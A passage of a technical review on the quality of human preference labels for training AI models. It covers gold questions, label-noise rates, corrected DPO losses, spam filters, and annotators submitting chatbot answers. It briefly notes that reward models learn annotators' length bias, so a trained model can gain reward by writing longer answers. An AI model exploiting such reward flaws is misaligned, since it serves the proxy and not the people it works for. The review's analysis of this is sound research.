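Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing some pairs to the same annotator twice and counting how often the two choices agree. Guessers agree with themselves half the time. If attentive people agree with themselves 90% of the time, about eight repeated pairs are enough to detect a guesser, even on pairs where a gold answer would be of little use. If attentive people agree with themselves 95% of the time, about 70 repeated pairs are enough to detect someone who guesses on a fifth of the pairs.

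These results depend on why people disagree. If people have different but stable tastes, repeats work much better than gold questions. If people are simply unsure, and would choose the first response 65% of the time whenever they saw the pair, they agree with themselves only 54.5% of the time, and repeats work worse. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated the preferences from real data but assumed the rate of self-agreement, trying several values. An organiser should measure that rate with a few trusted annotators before relying on the method.

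Repeating comparisons also doesn't help identify annotators who follow a simple rule. Someone who always chooses the longer response is perfectly consistent. Someone who always picks the response on the left is too, unless the organiser swaps the sides the second time. Then that annotator always chooses the other response and is easy to catch.

### Choosing gold pairs with a reward model

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, a companion paper by Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), argues that gold questions for preferences should have near-certain answers and look like all the other questions. It proposes using the pairs for which an existing reward model's predictions are most confident. On most of the six datasets tested, the model agreed with the recorded preference on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs with the highest confidence.

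This brings the required number of gold questions back towards eight, but the questions then test only attention. Pairs that are obvious to a reward model are obvious to almost anyone who reads them, so an attentive annotator with poor judgment will pass. The reward model was also trained on earlier annotators' labels, so any bias they shared, such as a preference for long answers, can end up in the gold answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having human experts filter the selected pairs.

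They tested the idea on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person was asked to choose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were gold, and could earn a bonus of half the base payment by answering both gold pairs correctly. For half the people, the gold pairs looked like the others. For the other half, the same gold pairs included an instruction such as "please select Response 2".

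| Gold pairs | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, if both gold answers were right | If at least one was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Look like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contain an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The hidden gold pairs separated the two groups by 11 points, and the instructions separated them by seven. With 45 people in each half and seven pairs to judge them on, that four-point difference could easily be chance. A guesser would get about 50% right, so people who failed but scored above 80% were mostly paying attention, and dismissing everyone who failed would lose many useful annotators. A guesser would also pass two gold questions a quarter of the time.

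### Paying for careful preferences

The multiplicative bonus for skipping doesn't suit close preferences. If honest people match the gold answer 65% of the time, they get all three gold questions right only 27% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a guesser. With a threshold of 75%, they would earn more by skipping, even if they have a firm preference. They would also earn more by predicting the popular answer than by giving their own opinion, which defeats the purpose of asking them.

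The two papers by Liu and colleagues compare simpler schemes. Under a bonus scheme, annotators get a fixed extra sum if they pass enough checks, while under proportional pay they get the same amount for each check they pass. Both papers assume that annotators dislike effort and risk, and that they choose how carefully to work after seeing the pay rule. The papers measure how far each scheme falls short of an ideal in which the company can observe effort directly.

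With n checks, the shortfall is proportional to 1/√(n log n) for a bonus and to 1/n for proportional pay. Going from 25 checks to 100 therefore cuts the shortfall by about 58% with a bonus and by 75% with proportional pay. Extra checks help less with a bonus because only the bonus has a pass mark. More checks make the result more predictable, so annotators can save effort by working closer to that mark, though some risk of failing remains.

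In this theory, proportional pay is better when there are many checks. But the formulas leave out the constants, so they don't show which scheme is better with 20 checks. Liu, Cai and colleagues add that a bonus gives the company clearer control over the minimum level of care. Their experiment on Prolific can't show which scheme is better, because everyone had the same bonus scheme.

The quality of the checks matters as well as their number. In the formulas of Liu, Wang and colleagues, if the company wants people to work carefully on nine pairs out of ten, one check on which attentive annotators match the gold answer 90% of the time is worth about 14 on which they match it 65% of the time. An organiser with money for only a few checks per person should use pairs with clear answers as checks and keep the close ones for learning what people prefer.

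## What noisy preference labels do to trained models

Random errors in preference labels mostly increase the number of labels a model needs. The model can still learn which responses people prefer when one label in five is wrong, but the number of labels required rises steeply as the error rate approaches one half. Systematic errors, such as a habit of choosing the longer response, do more lasting damage because the model learns them along with the real preferences.

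### How noisy the data are

Most published figures for label noise measure how often labels disagree with a reference, such as an expert's choice. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects such figures from work published in 2023 and 2024.

| Source of the labels | Data | Share that disagree with the reference |
|---|---|---|
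| Crowd annotators | MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots | 19–37% |
| AI judges | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| AI judges | Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots | 22–36% |
| AI judges | Summaries of Reddit posts | 22% |
| Reward models | Summaries of Reddit posts | 21–27% |
| Reward models | WebGPT, answers to questions | 35% |

A disagreement rate overstates the flip rate if the reference labels can be wrong too. When both labels have a flip rate of e and their errors are independent, they disagree with probability 2e(1−e). A disagreement rate of 19% then corresponds to a flip rate of 11%, and one of 37% to 25%. These flip rates are still too high if some of the disagreement reflects different tastes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, gives a similar rule of thumb that most real annotation noise is between 5% and 20%.

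### Where the 39% estimate comes from

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for label errors, on five public datasets. Cleanlab flags an item when its recorded label clearly conflicts with the prediction of a classifier that didn't see that label in training.

| Dataset | Samples | Share that Cleanlab flagged |
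|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | 355,456 | 47.8% |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Gao and colleagues put its training set at about 161,000 pairs, half the number of samples in the table, so the flagged items appear to be single responses labeled "preferred" or "rejected" rather than pairs. This matters because a rejected response can be excellent if the other one was better.

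Suppose every label is correct, and a classifier predicts "preferred" for any response of above-average quality. If the two responses in a pair vary independently, both fall on the same side of the average half the time. In each of those pairs, one correct label contradicts the classifier's prediction, so a quarter of all responses look mislabelled.

Responses to the same prompt also tend to be similar in quality, which raises the share. If quality is normally distributed, a correlation of 0.5 between the two responses raises the share to a third, and a correlation of 0.77 raises it to 39%, even if every label is correct. This is only an illustration, because Cleanlab's thresholds are not exactly the average. The other datasets fit this explanation. The three with low shares rate each response separately on a scale, while SHP, like HH-RLHF, records only which of two responses people preferred.

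Guessing is unlikely to explain so many errors, because random guessers would have to supply 78% of the labels to produce a flip rate of 39%. The estimate is better read as a list of items worth checking. Deleting every item on the list would discard many correct labels, most of them from pairs in which both responses are good or both are bad.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Experiments avoid this uncertainty by starting with labels that are treated as correct and reversing some of them. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 11 billion parameters to decide which responses were better. A language model with 770 million parameters generated eight responses to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They labelled the pairs using the reward model, reversed labels at rates from 5% to 50%, and trained the language model on them with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method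 that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They then measured the share of test prompts on which the reward model scored the trained model's response higher than the original model's.

The experiments covered summaries of Reddit posts and dialogue, with 5 to 10 runs per setting. When the flip rate was below 30%, raising it by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at a flip rate of 45%, where the win rate remained above one half, but training on completely random labels made the model worse.

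We should expect the steep fall near one half, because a label with a flip rate of e carries only 1−2e of the signal of a correct one, and the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of that signal. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a guarantee of this form for a corrected version of DPO, which needs about 1/(1−2e)² times as many comparisons as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels. The factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 6 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. A developer with plenty of data may hardly notice a factor of 1.6, but few could collect 100 times as many comparisons.

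More recent results for reward models show a similar pattern. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of the labels in the HelpSteer2 dataset with random ones, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on the data, and tested it on two standard benchmarks. HelpSteer2 contains about 8,700 comparisons, each with one of seven labels ranging from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other.

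| Labels replaced at random | Labels that now favour the wrong response | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The second column assumes that the original labels were not ties. Three of the seven possible labels favour the wrong response, so three sevenths of the replacements do too, and another seventh are ties. Even with three quarters of the labels replaced, the model kept most of its accuracy on both tests. The experiments used a single random seed, so differences of a point or two mean little.

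The same researchers tested noise they call "systematic shift", which moves each label one step up or down with equal probability. It hardly affected accuracy. The errors cancel out on average, and a single step can turn a weak preference into a tie but never reverse it. The result therefore doesn't show that reward models stay accurate when labels are consistently biased.

### Errors that more data won't cure

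If attentive people choose the better response in a pair 75% of the time, a random flip rate of 30% lowers that to 60%. A majority vote can still be right 95% of the time, but it needs 65 labels instead of nine.

Now suppose there are no random flips, but annotators favor long answers, so that extra length adds 1.5 to a response's reward in the Bradley–Terry model. If the worse response is longer, the better response's lead of 1.10 becomes a deficit of 0.40, and annotators choose it only 40% of the time. A majority of 65 labels is then right only about 5% of the time, and adding more labels makes the wrong result more likely.

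An overall agreement rate would not distinguish a preference for length from random errors. Annotators choose the better response 93% of the time when it is also the longer one. If it is the longer one in half of such pairs, the average is 67%, and a random flip rate of 17% would give the same average. The organiser could compensate for the random flips by collecting a little over twice as much data, but more data would not remove the preference for length.

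The reward model learns the extra 1.5 as part of the reward, so the model it trains can gain reward by writing more. Pan and colleagues describe how this stage amplifies errors in the labels, and note that AI judges often favour long answers that contain mistakes. A developer can fit length as a separate term and leave it out of the final score, but this also removes any real benefit of length, and the method only works for biases someone has thought to look for.

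Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of label noise. One reverses labels at random, another reverses them mainly when two responses are close, and a third adds random error to each response's score. They found no significant difference in harm among the three at the same flip rate. This makes sense for errors that average out, but the finding can't be extended to a shared preference for length, which consistently favors longer responses.

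Wrong answer keys are a more severe case of repeated error. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers training on problems whose answers a program can check. If a problem's key is wrong, no correct attempt at it earns the reward. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose, and the researchers found no safe level. When half the keys were wrong, every algorithm they tried, including several improved ones, ended 3.1% to 7.3% below ordinary training on clean data. These figures come from answer keys, so they don't transfer directly to preference labels.

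### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If flips are random and their rate is known, the organiser can remove their average effect from training. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) introduced the general method, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues applied it to preferences.

A *loss* measures how badly a model's prediction fits a label. Let A be the loss for the correct label of a pair and B the loss for the reversed one. The organiser sees the correct label with probability 1−e and the reversed one with probability e, without knowing which. The aim is to find numbers x and y so that

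x · loss(label) + y · loss(reversed label)

equals A on average. Averaging over the two cases gives

(1−e)(xA + yB) + e(xB + yA) = A.

This has to hold whatever A and B are. The terms in A must therefore add up to A, and the terms in B must cancel:

- (1−e)x + ey = 1
- ex + (1−e)y = 0.

The solution is x = (1−e)/(1−2e) and y = −e/(1−2e), so the corrected loss is

[(1−e) · loss(label) − e · loss(reversed label)] / (1−2e).

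Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 80%. With natural logarithms, A is 0.22 and B is 1.61. At a flip rate of 20%, the corrected loss is −0.24 if the organiser sees the correct label and 2.07 if the organiser sees the reversed one. The average is 0.8 × (−0.24) + 0.2 × 2.07 = 0.22, which equals A.

The correction has a cost. The two possible values always differ by (A−B)/(1−2e), so the variance due to flips is

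e(1−e)(A−B)² / (1−2e)².

| Flip rate e | Variance, as a multiple of (A−B)² |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.44 |
| 30% | 1.3 |
| 40% | 6 |
| 45% | 25 |

At a flip rate of one half, the formula divides by zero because the labels contain no information. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that without the division by 1−2e, the variance stays below a fixed limit at every flip rate. But the average difference in loss between a good model and a bad one then shrinks by the same factor, so it is no easier to tell them apart.

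The negative value in the example points to another difficulty, which is that the corrected loss has no lower limit. It keeps falling as a model becomes more certain of a label it has seen, because the loss for the reversed label grows without limit. A large network that can memorise its training labels can therefore keep lowering the loss by becoming more certain of all of them, including the wrong ones. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the correction adds e/(1−2e) to each label's pull on the model, so a label keeps pulling even after the model fits it, when an ordinary label would have stopped. At a flip rate of 40%, the added pull is 2, twice the strongest pull an ordinary label can have. Although the corrected loss is unbiased for any fixed model, developers still need to stop training early or otherwise limit memorisation.

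They also have to know the flip rate, e. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019), a paper on avoiding this requirement, calls it the bottleneck for using such methods in practice. Overestimating e is worse than underestimating it. Suppose people prefer a response 90% of the time and the true flip rate is 10%, so 82% of the labels favour it.

| Assumed flip rate | Preference that the corrected loss fits |
|---|---|
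| 0% | 82% |
| 5% | 86% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 15% | 96% |
| 20% | 103% |

A probability can't exceed 100%, so training never reaches the 103% in the last row, and the gap between the two rewards grows for as long as training continues. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values of e and comparing the results on held-out data. An organiser can also estimate the flip rate using gold pairs, which have obvious answers. If annotators get 20 of 200 such pairs wrong, the estimate is about 10%, with a standard error of two percentage points.

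A safer way to use the same estimate is to build the flips into the predicted probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model with guessers. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues call this method biased because its average loss differs from the loss on clean labels. But with enough data the loss is still lowest at the correct rewards, and a surprising label has only a limited effect.

### What label smoothing does instead

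Label smoothing looks similar, but it adds the reversed label's loss where the correction subtracts it:

(1−e) · loss(label) + e · loss(reversed label).

Smoothing stops a model from becoming too certain, since the best possible prediction is never 100%, but it doesn't undo the flips. In the example above, flips reduced a preference of 90% to 82%, and smoothing with e = 10% reduces it further, to 76%. The better response stays ahead, but by less than it would without smoothing.

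Ray Chowdhury and colleagues compared the methods by training GPT-2 Large to complete film reviews in a positive tone. They used 10,000 preference pairs with a flip rate of 40%, and a sentiment classifier scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Training method | Clean labels | Noisy labels, no correction | Smoothing | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

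Smoothing hurt DPO but helped when training used a separate reward model, possibly because a less certain reward model gives the second stage fewer extreme scores to exploit. The conditions suited the corrected loss because the flips were random and the researchers had kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment.

The corrected loss had a smaller advantage on Anthropic's dialogue data, with an assumed flip rate of 10%. Training a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters improved its win rate against the responses people had preferred by 46% with ordinary DPO, 39% with smoothing and 51% with the corrected loss. For GPT-2 Large, the improvements were 22%, 18% and 24%.

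Gao and colleagues also tried restraining the model by keeping it closer to its starting point and by using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Neither reduced the harm from noise, and higher dropout made the results significantly worse.

### Filtering and relabelling

Gao and colleagues had more success with filtering. They removed pairs whose two responses the judge scored similarly. An 80% confidence threshold removed more than half the data but consistently improved results for the two kinds of noise that affect close pairs most. It didn't help against random flips, and a 99% threshold left too little data whatever the kind of noise.

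The filter keeps every pair in which one response is clearly better, whichever response the annotator chose. Random flips are as common among these pairs as among close ones, so filtering does not change their rate. The confidence scores came from the same judge that defined the correct answers, so a real organiser could not filter as accurately.

A filter can instead discard labels that a reference model disagrees with. Suppose the flip rate is 20% and the reference model is right about 75% of pairs. Filtering then keeps 65% of the labels and reduces the share that are wrong from 20% to 8%. But every remaining label agrees with the reference model, so the remaining errors are systematic rather than random. On the quarter of pairs where that model is wrong, the filter has removed all the correct labels and kept all the incorrect ones.

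Relabelling, in which a model replaces the labels it disagrees with, has the same weakness. In this example it would also raise the flip rate, from 20% to 25%. On MT-Bench, AI judges disagreed with the reference about as often as crowd annotators did, so a model's labels will not necessarily be cleaner. Asking another person is safer when a model and an annotator disagree.

Pan and colleagues use a less rigid filter, SelectiveRM, which matches labels with the reward model's predictions for similar responses and leaves out the share that fits worst. They tested it on the three datasets with few flagged items, after flipping some labels themselves. Their main measure was R², the share of the variation in the clean test labels that the predictions explain.

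| Dataset | Ordinary training | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.64 | 0.77 |

Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a SelectiveRM reward model raised its scores on three safety tests by two to five percentage points. The SelectiveRM paper acknowledges that the method may fail when labelling errors follow a consistent pattern, because such errors fit their neighbours well.

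### Flip rates that vary from item to item

A single flip rate is rarely realistic for a whole dataset, because people make more mistakes on difficult pairs. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with a true preference of 95% and a flip rate of 5%, and half are hard, with a true preference of 70% and a flip rate of 35%. The average flip rate is 20%. Correcting every label for that average gives an estimated preference of 118% for the easy pairs, which is impossible, and 60% for the hard pairs, which is below the true 70%.

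Separate flip rates are difficult to learn because weak preferences and frequent flips can produce the same labels. If 70% of labels favour a response, the true preference could be 70% with no flips, or 90% with a flip rate of 25%. Telling these cases apart requires extra information. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) assumes that the chance of a flip depends on the content of a pair and on how its two responses are related. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) describes a version of DPO that changes how much each pair counts in training. This version has no explicit flip rates, but it adds a setting that may need tuning for each task.

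Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a small set of clean labels instead. Their method has two stages:

1. A small network predicts two flip rates for each response, one for good responses that get a bad label and one for bad responses that get a good label. Training adjusts these rates until the corrected labels, together with the texts they belong to, resemble the clean set.
2. The reward model trains on the noisy labels, using the corrected loss with each response's own rates.

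The clean set was 5% of the training data. They flipped labels in the other 95% at rates based on another reward model's predictions, so the noise followed a pattern that a network could learn. The table again shows R² on clean test labels. A negative R² means the predictions are worse than giving every response the average score.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
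| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Corrected loss, one flip rate | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Separate rates, built into the predicted probability | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Separate rates, corrected loss (CleanRM) | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| TrainRef, the best rival | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |

Most of the gain over using a single flip rate comes from letting the rates vary. CleanRM's lead over the best competing method is much smaller and depends on the measure. Several other methods have lower average absolute error than CleanRM on each dataset. The main comparison also lacks a reward model trained only on the clean 5%, which would show how much the noisy labels contribute.

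The better reward models led to safer language models. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.67 on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, after training against the uncorrected reward model. It scored 0.75 with TrainRef and 0.79 with CleanRM. However, CleanRM works on labels for single responses, such as likes, and its developers leave pairwise comparisons for future work.

### Spam in paid feedback work

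All these corrections treat labels as anonymous, which wastes information when the noise comes from a few people. Suppose a share s of the labels comes from guessers and the rest are honest. If the organiser can't tell who guessed, the flip rate is s/2, and for close pairs the data carry (1−s)² as much information as the same number of honest labels. This fraction rises to 1−s if the organiser can identify the guessers and remove their labels.

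| Share of labels from guessers | Flip rate | Value of the data, guessers unknown | Value of the data, guessers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 81% | 90% |
| 20% | 10% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

When half the labels are guesses, knowing who guessed helps as much as doubling the data. An organiser should therefore keep annotator identifiers and look for spammers before trying a loss function that corrects for label noise.

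Some of the spam reported in Scale AI's work for Google was machine-written text. If contributors also let a chatbot choose for them in preference comparisons, their labels, unlike guesses, might agree with a reference as often as those of careful people, as AI judges' labels do on MT-Bench. Gold questions could therefore miss them. But everyone who used the same chatbot would make the same mistakes, and the reward model would learn that chatbot's biases.

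### Bad votes in public rankings

Sites such as Chatbot Arena face a similar problem with unpaid votes. Visitors see responses from two unnamed chatbots and choose the better one, and the site uses the votes to rank the chatbots. Careless and dishonest visitors affect the ranking differently.

Suppose a chatbot has won 60% of 10,000 votes against average opponents, and a rival is ten points ahead on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means 10-to-1 odds of winning a vote. If the opponents' ratings stay the same, the chatbot would need about 355 dishonest votes in its favour, less than 4% of its total, to draw level. The same number of random votes would lower its rating by about 2.5 points. They would lower the rival's by a similar amount if it received as many, so random voting mostly brings ratings closer together without changing their order.

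If the site shows 100 chatbots equally often, a particular one appears in one comparison out of 50. To cast those 355 votes, the cheat would have to go through nearly 18,000 comparisons and recognise the chatbot each time it appeared. A program could do much of this work.

The disagreement between AI judges and Chatbot Arena's visitors gives only a loose upper limit on the share of careless votes. Half of all random votes disagree with any judge, so a disagreement rate of 22% to 36% means at most 44% to 72% of the votes were random. The true share is probably much lower, since the judges also make mistakes and people have different tastes.

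If one account cast all the dishonest votes, the site could find it easily, because an honest visitor would choose a chatbot with a 60% win rate 20 times in a row only about once in 27,000 tries. But someone who spreads the votes over hundreds of accounts leaves only one or two per account, too few to estimate anyone's reliability. The site then has to look for other signs, such as a sudden rise in votes for one chatbot or many new accounts from the same network.

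## Telling spam from honest disagreement

Labels alone rarely show whether an annotator is a spammer. In two crowds with known spammers, most spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out kept giving the same answer instead of guessing at random. People who submit a chatbot's choices are even harder to find, because they agree with one another. A filter based on agreement can therefore keep spammers and remove honest people with unusual tastes. Telling spammers from honest annotators takes other evidence, such as answers to repeated questions and records of how people worked.

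### How known spammers answer

Most of the weights and filters described so far assume that spammers guess. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, looked for real data to test this assumption. They needed datasets with several people's answers to each question, including answers from known spammers. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered qualified, because most of the others didn't mark who the spammers were or no longer included their answers.

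| | DICES-350 | Mechanical Turk survey |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Rate the safety of chatbot conversations | Give opinions about crowd work |
| Annotators | 123 | 207 |
| Known spammers | 19 (15%) | 40 (19%) |
| Questions, all answered by everyone | 350 | 16 |
| Possible answers | 3 | 7 |

Fleisig and colleagues compared three common ways to score annotators. MACE assumes that a person answers each question either correctly or out of personal habit, and estimates how often each person does each. CrowdTruth measures how closely a person agrees with the other annotators and with the combined answer, giving less weight to disagreement on ambiguous items. The third score is the person's average agreement with everyone else, measured by Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance. They then removed more and more of the lowest-scoring people and checked how many were spammers.

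Filtering separates spammers from other annotators more accurately than removing no one only if more than half of those removed are spammers. On the survey, no filter met this condition at any cutoff. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa met it when they removed fewer than 10% of the annotators. They did best at 2% to 4%, which is at most five people, so even at the best cutoff at least 14 of the 19 spammers stayed in the data.

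Removing more people also distorted the results. On the survey, the average answers stayed close to those of the known non-spammers until about 5% of the annotators had been removed, and then drifted. On DICES-350, CrowdTruth caused this drift much sooner than the other filters did. It also reduced the variety of answers the most on both datasets.

Most spammers' answers were about as varied as other people's. The few who stood out, mainly on DICES-350, hardly varied their answers, and agreement with other annotators is a poor way to catch them. If honest annotators each independently call 70% of conversations safe, two of them agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but someone who always answers "safe" agrees with each of them 70% of the time.

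Tests with artificial spammers showed the same weakness. All three filters were good at finding people who clicked at random. When the spammers always gave the most common answer, filtering with CrowdTruth or kappa gave worse results than removing nobody. MACE found all of these spammers on DICES-350 but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, so someone who always chose it seemed accurate.

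Two datasets are enough to show that a filter can work on simulated spam and fail on real spam, but not how common each kind of spammer is. Neither dataset contains preference comparisons. The spammer labels come from checks that reportedly used attention questions, metadata and the answers themselves. If those checks flagged people for repeating one answer, the finding that detectable spammers repeat themselves is partly a result of the labeling. Any spammer the checks missed counts as honest. An annotator who always picks the same side is also easy to spot in preference comparisons when the sides are shuffled.

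### Annotators who submit a chatbot's answers

A spammer can now use AI to produce labels instead of guessing or repeating one answer. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors who were helping to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for doing so. Mercor, a company that supplies such contractors, has had the same problem, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI*. A spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that Mercor had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI outputs, although they have to install time-tracking software. Neither Cox nor Tangermann says how common this is.

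In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid 250 people to answer questions about drones and privacy, and recorded what they copied and pasted. They suspected chatbot use if someone both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted using a chatbot. The same short survey produced suspicion rates of 8% on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Everyone had an approval rate above 98%, so this common entry requirement did not screen out the suspected chatbot users. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a chatbot, and the Mechanical Turk figure may include people who ticked "yes" at random.

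In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowds, 44 had seen answers that they believed came from a chatbot. Six of those 44 kept such answers without any special treatment.

Agreement-based weights favour annotators who use chatbots, because chatbots give consistent answers. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) found very high agreement among repeated annotations from one model, even with a setting meant to vary its output. Different models can also agree with each other more than they agree with people. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), GPT-4 and Llama labelled the themes in conversations about health and vaccines. On the F1 scale, where 1 is a perfect match, they scored 0.62 against each other, but only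 0.47 and 0.44 against the majority labels of a human crowd.

Suppose ten annotators compare responses, and each honest annotator picks the more popular response 65% of the time. The other three submit the choices of a single chatbot, which also picks the more popular response 65% of the time.

| | Average agreement with the other nine |
|---|---|
| Each honest annotator | 54.5% |
| Each chatbot user | 64.6% |

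The chatbot users have the three highest scores, although they know no more than the other annotators about what people like. The weighting method counts their shared choices as evidence of skill, as it does with any other copying.

Honest annotators can also end up copying the same answers if the organiser shows them a model's suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues tested this on 410 people, with five people for each passage. Without suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed, and all five chose 8%. With suggestions, those figures rose to 81–87% and 28–38%, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. People failed the basic comprehension checks about as often in every version, so passing such checks doesn't show that someone judged independently.

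### When there is no single right answer

Every method that estimates reliability from agreement treats disagreement as error, at least on average. But two careful people can prefer different responses.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied comparisons from two datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, with four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, with three to five each). They called a pair divided if annotators favoured different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divided, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded likely causes, often several for one pair.

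| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Mistakes or malfunctions in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The counts alone are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because occasional mistakes can also split many votes. If every pair had a right answer and each of four annotators independently missed it 12% of the time, about 40% of the pairs would still get a split vote. The listed causes don't rule out mistakes either, because the researchers inferred them from the responses and did not ask the annotators. If someone clicks at random on a pair in which one response is much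 longer, the result can look like a disagreement about length.

Other data show that disagreement does depend on the item. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured disagreement by Gini impurity, the chance that two randomly drawn answers differ. Among crowd workers, it was 10 percentage points higher for texts that had divided an earlier group of human annotators than for texts that group had agreed on unanimously. People who guess at everything would disagree equally on both. The result therefore rules out pure guessing, but it doesn't show that the remaining disagreement is a matter of taste, because difficult texts also cause more honest mistakes.

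It matters how a reward model handles pairs of responses that annotators disagree about, whatever the reason for the disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined scores, which run from 1 to 5. On average, the model scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, and still 1.34 points apart when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. Their alternative model predicts a range of scores for each response and was better at recognising pairs that annotators disagreed about.

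In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked twenty Malaysian participants to judge AI responses to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three participants saw each prompt with three responses, and could accept as many as they liked instead of having to choose one. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses each won a majority, so choosing a single winner would discard responses that most participants accepted. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence, which can defensibly be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

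The 79% mostly reflects how readily people accepted responses. They accepted 625 of the 963 they judged, or 65%. If each judgment were an independent draw at that rate, a response would win a majority 72% of the time, and at least two of the three responses would win one for 80% of prompts. We therefore can't infer anything about distinct cultural viewpoints from the figure, although some of the written reasons describe them. The figure does show that a less preferred response can still be acceptable, which a label for "better" doesn't record.

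### Preferences that change when people are asked again

Some answers may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on survey research, which has found since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. The paper calls such answers *non-attitudes*. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot and could have formed a different one if the question had been worded differently. A person may also have a firm preference but read the question differently from everyone else, for instance taking "helpful" to mean comforting rather than informative.

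They tested this with PRISM, in which people rated chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Both use scales of about 100 points. When the same person in PRISM rated two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (20%). One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and a person's two ratings within a pair differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

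Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 of the PRISM cases, in which the exchanges were exactly identical, and judged 57% of them to be non-attitudes. All 44 had been selected for their inconsistency, so the 57% figure doesn't apply to human feedback in general. The 25 non-attitudes are less than 4% of the 683 cases, but it would be fairer to compare them only with the identical exchanges, of which there were fewer.

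In PluriHarms, inconsistent people also gave lower harm ratings. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. A filter that seems to test only reliability would therefore have made the crowd stricter.

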